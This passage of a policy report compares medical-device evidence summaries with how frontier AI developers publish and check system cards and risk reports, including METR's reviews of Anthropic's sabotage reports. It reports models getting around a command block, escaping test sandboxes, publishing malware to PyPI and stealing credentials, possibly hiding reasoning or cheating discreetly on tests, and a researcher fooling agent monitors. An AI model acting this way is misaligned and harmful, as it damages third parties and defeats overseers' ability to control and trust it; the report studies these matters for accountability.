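SSEDs let outsiders discover how thin the evidence for many devices was, but later SSEDs show little sign that this exposure pushed companies towards better trials. In the data from Swanson and colleagues, the share of pivotal trials with randomisation rose from 33% (16 of 48) to 37% (43 of 117), and the share with blinding from 10% to 14%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Dhruva and colleagues found that 27% of studies were randomised, but that figure is not directly comparable because they also counted supporting studies. Fixed targets were common in approvals from 2019 to 2023, a decade or more after their article, which is further evidence against a marked improvement.

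Damkjær and colleagues cite one study of devices for blood vessels that found a move in the other direction, towards less strict evidence at approval and more studies afterwards. Only about a third of the later studies that the FDA had ordered from companies were complete and published within eight to ten years.

These findings suggest that publishing summaries is not enough by itself to make companies produce stronger evidence. They don't show that the summaries had no effect, because nobody knows what the evidence would have looked like without them. The FDA decides what evidence a company needs, and the law requires it to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will do. A company that can win approval with a performance goal and 191 patients, the median in Mooghali's sample, has little reason to pay for a randomised trial just because the public will later read about it. The 2007 law,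 by contrast, gave companies a specific duty to register trials and post results, and both became much more common afterwards.

### Who reads the summaries

Public criticism could still change companies' behaviour if doctors avoided poorly tested devices. That would require doctors to read the summaries, or at least hear about them, and direct evidence on whether they do is hard to find. Chang and colleagues suggested that clinicians "might not be aware of" the FDA's summaries, but had not surveyed any clinicians. Grens reported in *Device Trials Go Unpublished* that they also thought the documents "are not easy to access".

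Research on how hospitals choose devices offers only indirect evidence about whether surgeons use the summaries. Damkjær and colleagues found 17 such studies. In one, 90 orthopaedic surgeons rated clinical evidence as the most important factor in choosing a new implant. In others, staff described relying on personal experience, and hospitals gave growing weight to total cost and volume discounts. Surgeons may want clinical evidence and still never open an SSED. There is even less evidence about patients.

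Researchers are the readers who have clearly used the summaries. Of the 139 studies that Damkjær and colleagues found, 28% drew on the FDA's premarket approval data. A doctor who has never seen an SSED can learn from researchers' articles that the evidence for a whole class of devices is weak, but usually not whether a particular valve is a good choice for a particular patient.

So it is important that researchers can search and download summaries in bulk. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* compares 20 regulators' databases as of May 2025 and finds most hard to search without a product code or an exact name. Eudamed's advanced search options are limited and difficult for non-experts. The Commission could improve them for much less than the cost of translating the summaries, and could publish download figures at the same time. A survey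 of surgeons who had recently chosen an implant would do more than those figures to show whether anyone in a clinic reads an SSCP.

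## What frontier AI developers publish and who checks it

California, New York and the EU have rules under which frontier AI developers publish some account of the risks of their models. None of these rules requires an outsider to compare the account with the evidence behind it, as a notified body does for an SSCP. Some developers have arranged outside checks voluntarily. The best documented of these checks is a 2025 review of a risk report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The reviewers got Anthropic to correct a statement about how it had trained a model, which is more than validation of an SSCP is designed to do.

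### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card, the developer's own account of a model at release, has no official template. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 was more than 100 pages long, whereas the FDA asks device companies for a summary of about 10 to 15 pages.

The developer chooses the tests and writes up the results. Outsiders sometimes also test a model before release. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an early version of Opus 4. Outside testers can confirm that a card reports their own findings correctly, but they usually can't tell whether the developer has described its other tests fairly or left some out.

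A risk report is closer to a safety case, because the developer argues for a conclusion about a particular danger. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The report describes itself as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it.

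OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

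OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It covers research, use by employees and public release. A model cannot advance to another stage until it and its safeguards have passed a safety review, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. The safety review seems to be OpenAI's own. No complete safety case appears to be public, so outsiders can't judge how good the arguments are.

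A safety case is mainly for the people deciding whether to continue training or release the model, so it would be unfair to criticise it for being hard for the public to read. For the same reason, its closest equivalent among device documents is the confidential technical documentation. OpenAI lacks a public summary of each case.

OpenAI does publish some unfavourable facts. In its November statement, it disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Employees can flag incidents for possible disclosure, and disagreements go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The company therefore decides what to disclose, unless the law requires a report.

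### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law would not cover a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing power.

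When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can put all of this in the system card. The act doesn't require outside evaluation of each model, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Nobody has to confirm that a redaction was justified, but an investigator could later compare the public text with the retained original.

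The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The penalty gives developers a reason to be accurate, but the attorney general would need grounds to suspect that a summary was wrong. Those grounds would most likely come from an employee, and the act protects certain staff who report serious dangers.

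Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public doesn't see these.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach. The developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and has 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. That office could develop the expertise to assess these frameworks, but the law doesn't require it to validate them before publication.

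**The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter comes closest to the European device system. The developer sends a full Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally before putting the model on the market. The report describes the developer's tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also include any available reports from independent outside evaluators. Developers generally have to use such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

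The public gets a shortened version of the full report, without sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken the safeguards. The code requires this version only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a developer could argue that a particular model doesn't need one. By contrast, an SSCP is compulsory for every device in its category. The AI Office has both versions of the report and could compare them, but the code doesn't require it to. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, though the AI Act still applies to the company.

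Developers can use the same documents for several of these regimes. OpenAI, for example, has a governance framework for models that fall under the Californian act or the EU's rules. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

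Each company is supposed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. Auditors are to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the clause quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

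The audit checks how the company works, so it is closer to a notified body's audit of a manufacturer's quality system than to its validation of an SSCP. An auditor could find that every monitor was running properly without reading the system card. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the accord's four layers provides for publishing them.

The accord originally had no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by 31 December. They are also to form the internal teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

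The auditors will therefore start a month before the companies must have minimum standards to audit against. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

It is also unclear who would qualify as an auditor. OpenAI has backed two relevant California bills, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Common standards would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient auditor.

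The arrangements compare as follows:

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Against what | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Nobody has to | No fixed file | The card |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk reports | Anthropic | An internal team and METR | The unredacted report and other material from Anthropic | The report, with redactions, and METR's review |
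| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | Apparently OpenAI itself | Its own tests and monitoring | A general account of the process |
| SB 53 transparency report | The developer | Nobody before publication, though the attorney general can sue later | Unredacted information that the developer must keep | Summaries, with reasons for redactions |
| RAISE Act safety framework | The developer | A state office oversees developers but does not validate the text | No fixed file | The framework, with redactions |
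| EU Model Report | The developer | The AI Office receives it | Test results and any outside evaluators' reports | A shortened version, where necessary |
| Audit under the White House accord | An outside auditor | A board committee receives it | The company's controls | Nothing that the accord requires |

### METR's review of the pilot report

The pilot report covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and nine ways a model might sabotage its developer or others, such as poisoning the training data of future models or planting hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic based its case on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

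METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and finished on 28 October, about five months after the release of Opus 4, so the review was not a condition of release. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team received the full report and the version with Anthropic's proposed redactions. The team also received a draft of the internal review, samples of data from the tests behind the system card, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous abilities. It could ask staff questions in a shared chat channel.

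METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance in the areas being assessed. Another was that Anthropic had withheld nothing essential for estimating the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

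Models such as Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they respond, and Anthropic monitors this text, called the *chain of thought*, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for expressing bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later used the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discuss how it had handled such pressure.

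A reviewer who only compared the report with the company's own answers would probably have missed the problem, because Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer. METR found it by asking for the evidence behind that answer. This is closer to how a notified body's clinician assesses a trial than to how a summary is validated.

METR assessed 16 claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low. It also listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, but thought none was serious enough to overturn that conclusion.

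The first significant issue concerned hidden motives. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 were deceiving people, it would have had to devise its strategy without any written reasoning, which seemed very unlikely for a model with such limited abilities. METR replied that hiding a motive might not require a strategy, because it could come naturally to the model or be a habit learned in training.

The same argument weakened the evidence from Anthropic's behavioural tests. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it, and METR thought Opus 4 might be able to do this without mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic's case relied heavily on those tests, so METR thought it was stated too confidently. METR was still not very worried, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

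METR's other significant complaint was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and that current models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were none.

One minor but technical disagreement was about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a good score by cheating, for example by writing code that passes a test without doing the job. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, which might have taught the model to cheat more discreetly. Anthropic's main evidence against this was that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic expected the mentions to fall faster if the model were learning to hide its cheating. METR didn't think there was a clear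 reason to expect that.

An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication, so the review improved the report. But the public sees only the corrected text and the earlier totals, and can't tell how serious the original problems were. The same is true of an SSCP that has been through several rounds of questions.

Anthropic decided what to redact from the public version. The redactions were fairly small and covered how it filters training data, how it trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR had both versions and confirmed that the public one marked every redaction in place and that the removed material fitted those reasons. It thought the redactions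 struck a reasonable balance between those aims and transparency.

METR did ask for more on one subject, how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an estimate of *effective compute*, the computing power it would take to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. The final report discloses that Anthropic gave METR such an estimate, but the estimate itself stayed confidential. METR said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were these estimates and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR could not directly verify the estimates, so it had to rely on Anthropic for them, and the public had to rely on METR's assessment.

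Anthropic could also review METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. That understanding was informal, and a reviewer working with a less cooperative developer would want it in the contract.

### Taking the developer's word

In comments on the same review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust. It said its methods would not work against a developer that tried to manipulate the process.

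As a partial safeguard, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers in its internal chat, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a weak check, and interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk.

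In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

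### Reviews in 2026

METR has continued to review Anthropic's reports. In March, METR (2026) published a review of the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development. That review covered one section of a longer risk report, so it is not an endorsement of the rest.

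Each review came in two versions because Anthropic revised its text in response to the review or while it was under way. METR published both versions of each review and explained how they differed, which is more than an SSCP's revision history offers. But each second version assessed changes that Anthropic had not yet made public. METR expected the public text to match in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised another review if any change affected its opinion. BSI asks that the final version of an SSCP have exactly the same content as the draft it validated, which avoids this problem.

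METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from several companies' internal use of AI. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas under earlier arrangements METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, but warns that the pilot behind the report was not designed to provide robust accountability.

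Some of the most useful evidence came from testing a safeguard directly, which produced results that comparing a system card with a file could not have. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to its internal systems, trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

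METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, so this work extends beyond Anthropic. But it depends on companies agreeing to take part, and a developer that expects an embarrassing review can decline. The published reviews may therefore make the industry look better than it is.

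## Drafting and checking a summary for a frontier AI model

Nobody seems to have proposed using the SSED or the SSCP as a format for AI models, so the draft below is an experiment. It applies the SSCP's headings to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. The entries come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models and its launch post. The judgments about whether each entry is complete are this report's inferences, not Anthropic's.

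Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities, or building rival frontier models. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners, initially organisations that defend important software.

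### The headings filled in

"Filled" means that the public documents contain enough for an adequate entry. Some of the SSCP's headings take up more than one row.

| SSCP heading | Entry for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Two versions of one Anthropic model, released on 9 June 2026 | Filled |
| 2. Intended purpose | General use for Fable 5, cyber defence by vetted partners for Mythos 5, and a policy on banned uses | Partly filled: no list of uses that the tests support |
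| 3. Description and earlier versions | Text output only; new safeguards; comparisons with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview | Partly filled: only a general account of the training data |
| 4. Risks measured in tests | Rates of harmful answers, successful attacks and failed safeguards | Filled |
| 4. Harm in real use | No rate per user or session | Not public |
| 4. Risk of catastrophe | "Very low" from the model's own misbehaviour; "low" from chemical and biological weapons | Partly filled: no probabilities |
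| 5. Evidence from other models | Some tests used an earlier version, or Opus 4.8 | Filled |
| 5. Tests before release | Methods and results for dozens of tests | Partly filled: most transcripts are closed |
| 5. Follow-up | A later risk report and continuing outside tests | Partly filled: no dates |
| 6. Alternatives | Opus 4.8, and other developers' models on some tests | Filled |
| 7. Users and training | Vetting for Mythos 5; advice to developers on extra safeguards | Partly filled: no vetting criteria |
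| 8. Standards | Two sets of safety rules | Partly filled: both are Anthropic's own |
| 9. Revision history | Dated corrections on 11 and 25 June | Filled |

The card runs to more than 300 pages, so the writer of a summary would spend most of their time deciding what to leave out.

The largest gap is information on harm in real use. Anthropic does report that, when its own staff used Mythos 5 before release, its monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In one case, a rule blocked the command "git", so the model ran it under another name. A summary should give the number of responses next to the rate, because 0.01% of a million is 100 cases and 0.01% of a billion is 100,000.

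The row on evidence from other models corresponds to the SSCP's statement on equivalence. It matters because, for some of the biological and chemical tests, experts used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that would help with almost anything. This was sensible, since refusals hide what a model can do. But Anthropic did not directly compare that version with the final one, and only expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

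The tests of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking are a similar case. Anthropic invited the public to look for *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, but the model they attacked was Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The public made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. A separate private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions. In the launch post, Anthropic cites "over 1,000 hours of testing" as evidence for Fable 5's safeguards without mentioning in the same passage that the testing was on Opus 4.8. An SSCP would need to include a sentence stating which model was tested.

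The SSCP's 13 items for each clinical study don't suit AI tests very well. *STREAM* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, has a better list. Developers who follow it explain how they built and graded a test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how well people did on the same tasks. A writer could use this list to fill in section 5 of the summary, but would need to adapt it for other kinds of test.

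### Writing the risk entries

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI model will read while doing a task. The model may then obey the attacker instead of the user. A vague entry on this risk would be:

> The model is highly resistant to prompt injection.

An entry that follows the European guide would be closer to this invented one, which uses the figures in the card:

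> In a test of web browsing, professional attackers tried to mislead Mythos 5 ten times in each of 129 scenarios. With the safeguards in use at release, 6.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 25 of the scenarios. For Opus 4.8 in a similar reasoning mode, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. New safeguards stopped every attack in this test, but Anthropic had not yet deployed them.

The card's executive summary omits the browsing test, in which Mythos 5 did 13 times worse than Opus 4.8 with equivalent safeguards. That result appears only in the body, on page 97. In the summary, Anthropic describes the model as broadly comparable with its predecessors in this area. It mentions the tests of coding and computer use, in which Mythos 5 scored between the two earlier models, and an outside test in which it achieved the best result so far. The summary therefore gives a better impression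 of the model than the browsing result does.

A validator should query an omission like this, because an SSCP must cover both favourable and unfavourable results. It doesn't look like concealment, since Anthropic published the full table and had already built a fix.

Rates for AI models also depend heavily on how people reach the model. Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout 96% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm on Anthropic's own website and app, but only 58% when testers used the interface for outside developers without any standing instructions. These figures are uncertain by 6 and 14 percentage points respectively, but the difference is still large. A summary that gave only the higher figure would be accurate but would mislead anyone building a counselling service on the model.

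### The cybersecurity incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during safety tests. Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

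Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the first account. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist. The model decided to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it first tried to get a phone number so that it could set one up. It looked for money to pay for a number but failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

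The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test. On 23 July, Anthropic started checking 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

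In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. At one point it recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then rejected the idea, partly because the systems' calendar showed 2026.

By 9 September, Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding in a longer assessment that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers reran the model from points in the original transcript and added clues that the internet was real, it became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same system responses without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise them as real.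 Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had said.

Anthropic still considers the behaviour narrow. The models kept working on the task they were given, never tried to hide their actions, and did not coordinate with other copies of themselves. Anthropic's later tests suggest that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July.

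### The revision that the incidents would have required

The September assessment covers a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Of these four, only the PyPI attack belongs in the summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the other three involved different models. A second Mythos 5 incident also belongs there. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

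The following revision is invented, but its facts come from Anthropic:

> **4. Corrective actions.** During a test, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then broke into a security company. The model had been told it was offline, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026. It has since added monitoring and set requirements for outside companies that test models without safeguards. **5. Evidence.** Tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated repeat of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Later models did so in about 30%. It is uncertain how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation. **5. Follow-up.** METR is to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic plans to assess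 the separate incident that UK AISI reported on 4 August.

The revision would also need to state whether Anthropic still rates the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "very low", and why. In June, Anthropic based that rating partly on internal use, in which worrying behaviour had been infrequent and of kinds Anthropic had seen before.

The revision history would look like this. The first three rows describe real versions of the card, and the last three are entries that an SSCP-style summary would have added.

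| Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | First version |
| 11 June | New behaviour for the safeguard against building rival models |
| 25 June | Risk from misbehaviour corrected from "low" to "very low" |
| 30 July | PyPI attack added, with an operational failure as the main cause |
| August | UK AISI incident added |
| 9 September | Cause of the PyPI attack changed to include recklessness and biased reasoning |

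Annual updates, the norm for most SSCPs, would have been far too slow. A better rule would require a revision, marked as provisional, within days of any serious incident. The label matters because an explanation can match the transcript and still be inadequate. A validator who checked the July explanation against the transcript would have confirmed it, because Mythos 5 had written that it was in a simulation. Only new experiments showed that the explanation was inadequate.

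Users might also look in the history for Anthropic's suspension of access to both models in June. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US Department of Commerce had lifted export controls on the models, and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The SSCP's heading for corrective actions covers only the manufacturer's own measures, so an AI version would need a line for government restrictions.

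### Mistakes in real system cards

Anthropic's corrections are useful for comparing ways to check a summary because they are examples of real errors. The change from "low" to "very low" on 25 June fixed a mismatch between the executive summary and the body of the card. The earlier wording had made the model look riskier than Anthropic believed it was.

The card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also contained a mistake. One test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small AI system. The card gave Sonnet 4.6's result as 16.53 times, but the correct figure was 22.33, so the card understated a potentially dangerous ability by about a quarter. The wrong figure matches Claude Opus 4.5's result, so somebody probably copied it from the wrong place.

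The same test had a deeper fault. Anthropic had run it on virtual machines with different processors, so a model's score depended partly on which processor it happened to get. When Anthropic repeated the test on identical hardware, the result for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 34.77 to 50.67. Comparing the old card with the old test records would not have revealed the fault, because the two matched.

The table shows which mistakes each arrangement would probably have found. Apart from the last column, the entries are inferences.

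| Mistake | An agency writes the summary | An outsider validates every summary | An outsider samples some entries | Nobody outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" instead of "very low" | Probably | Yes | Only if sampled | Anthropic corrected it after 16 days |
| Wrong speed-up for Sonnet 4.6 | Probably | Yes | Only if sampled | Anthropic disclosed it in a later card |
| Different processors in the speed test | Only if it examines the test | No | No | Anthropic found it |
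| PyPI attack | Only if it searches the transcripts | No | Very unlikely | Anthropic found it after OpenAI's disclosure |

The surprisingly good results in the last column are biased because the table includes only mistakes that Anthropic found and chose to publish. Nobody knows how many other mistakes remain, or whether a less open developer would have disclosed the ones listed here.

### An agency writes the summary

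If a government agency wrote the summary, as the FDA does, the developer would not choose which results to emphasise. The agency could use the same tests and wording for every developer, which would make models easier to compare. It would also be accountable for the text.

In *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research organisation, drew on the FDA to argue that developers of large AI models should have to show regulators that their products are safe, with scrutiny continuing after release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?*, arguing that a simple copy of the FDA's approval system would fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are so uncertain. Both works discuss approval and oversight in general, not the public summary.

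The agency would need a legal right to the developer's records and enough specialists to understand them. UK AISI shows that a government can build such expertise. Within hours of getting access to Fable 5's final safeguards, AISI staff developed a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They were still working when Anthropic released the model, so an official summary would have been late or incomplete unless Anthropic had delayed the release.

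An agency also has its own reasons to leave things out of a summary. The FDA, for example, left out its reviewers' objections to the nerve stimulator. An AI agency that had allowed a model's release would likewise want to defend that decision. An agency without the power to approve models would have less to defend, but it might find it harder to get the records.

### An accredited outsider validates every summary

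In the European arrangement, the developer writes the summary and the checker compares a limited number of statements with the evidence. Its main advantage is that the work is manageable. If a summary contained 200 figures and each took 15 minutes to trace, the comparison would take 50 hours. A good check might take several times as long, but that would still be reasonable for a product with many millions of users.

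The checker would need more than the system card, because comparing the summary with the card would only show whether the two agree. Device companies have to compile technical documentation, and AI developers would need an equivalent file containing test records, methods, unpublished results, incident reports and the risk assessment. Someone would have to define what the file must contain, because otherwise a developer could pass the check by leaving out unfavorable results.

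*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against standards. Validating a summary could be one part of such an audit. Validating only the summary would be cheaper, but a summary could be accurate even if the developer's security was poor.

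The arrangement fails when readers expect too much from it. A validated summary of Mythos 5 in June would not have mentioned the PyPI attack, because no one had noticed it yet. The transcript may already have existed, since Anthropic normally runs these tests before release. A label such as "independently validated" could have given readers false confidence. The first page should list what the checker compared and what it did not assess.

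### An outsider samples some of them

Checking a sample of entries takes less work than checking them all, and it can deter carelessness if developers don't know which entries the checker will choose. The EU's deferred checks on lower-risk implants are somewhat similar, although the Medical Device Coordination Group expects notified bodies to validate every summary eventually.

Checking a random selection of summaries would work badly for frontier AI, because only a few developers release such models and the selection might miss the most dangerous one. Sampling entries within every summary makes more sense. Suppose a checker traces 20 randomly chosen figures out of 200. The chance of finding an error is 10% if one figure is wrong and about 66% if ten are. Sampling is therefore quite good at detecting sloppy work but would probably miss a single serious mistake.

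Random sampling is even worse at finding rare events in the underlying records. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, the checker would have had to read about 55,000 runs. Anthropic instead used AI to search the records for signs of internet access, but that first search missed some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million.

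A checker should therefore always trace the entries that could do the most damage if wrong, such as the risk ratings, safeguard results and incidents, and trace a sample of the rest.

### Nobody outside checks

Letting the developer write and check its own summary is the fastest option, and it avoids showing dangerous or commercially valuable information to another organisation. Anthropic's corrections show that a developer can find and publish its own mistakes. But this arrangement works only if the developer is willing to embarrass itself or the law punishes false statements strongly enough, and readers can't easily tell whether either condition is met.

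Before publishing the card, Anthropic tried an unusual substitute by asking an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to compare the chapter on the new model's behaviour with discussions in the company's internal chat channels. The earlier model was told to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns. This is very close to what a notified body does with an SSCP, except that the checker belongs to the company.

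Mythos Preview judged the chapter fair, but wrote that it did not cover every problem fixed during development and that Anthropic had expected some of the declines as side effects of other improvements. Anthropic thought the review was reasonable but slightly more favorable than the model's own list of concerns justified. The reviewer also mistakenly wrote as if it were the model under assessment.

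The review is promising as a first pass because an AI model can read far more internal discussion than a person can. But the developer trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided which channels it could see. The review also covered only one chapter, not the executive summary, which contained the mismatch between "low" and "very low". An outside checker could run a different developer's model over the same records, then investigate whatever it flagged.

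### A model with no single intended use

A heart valve has a single function, but people use Fable 5 for many purposes, including writing software, analysing contracts and talking about their problems. No summary could cover every use, and Carpenter and Ezell's point that the product is hard to define also applies.

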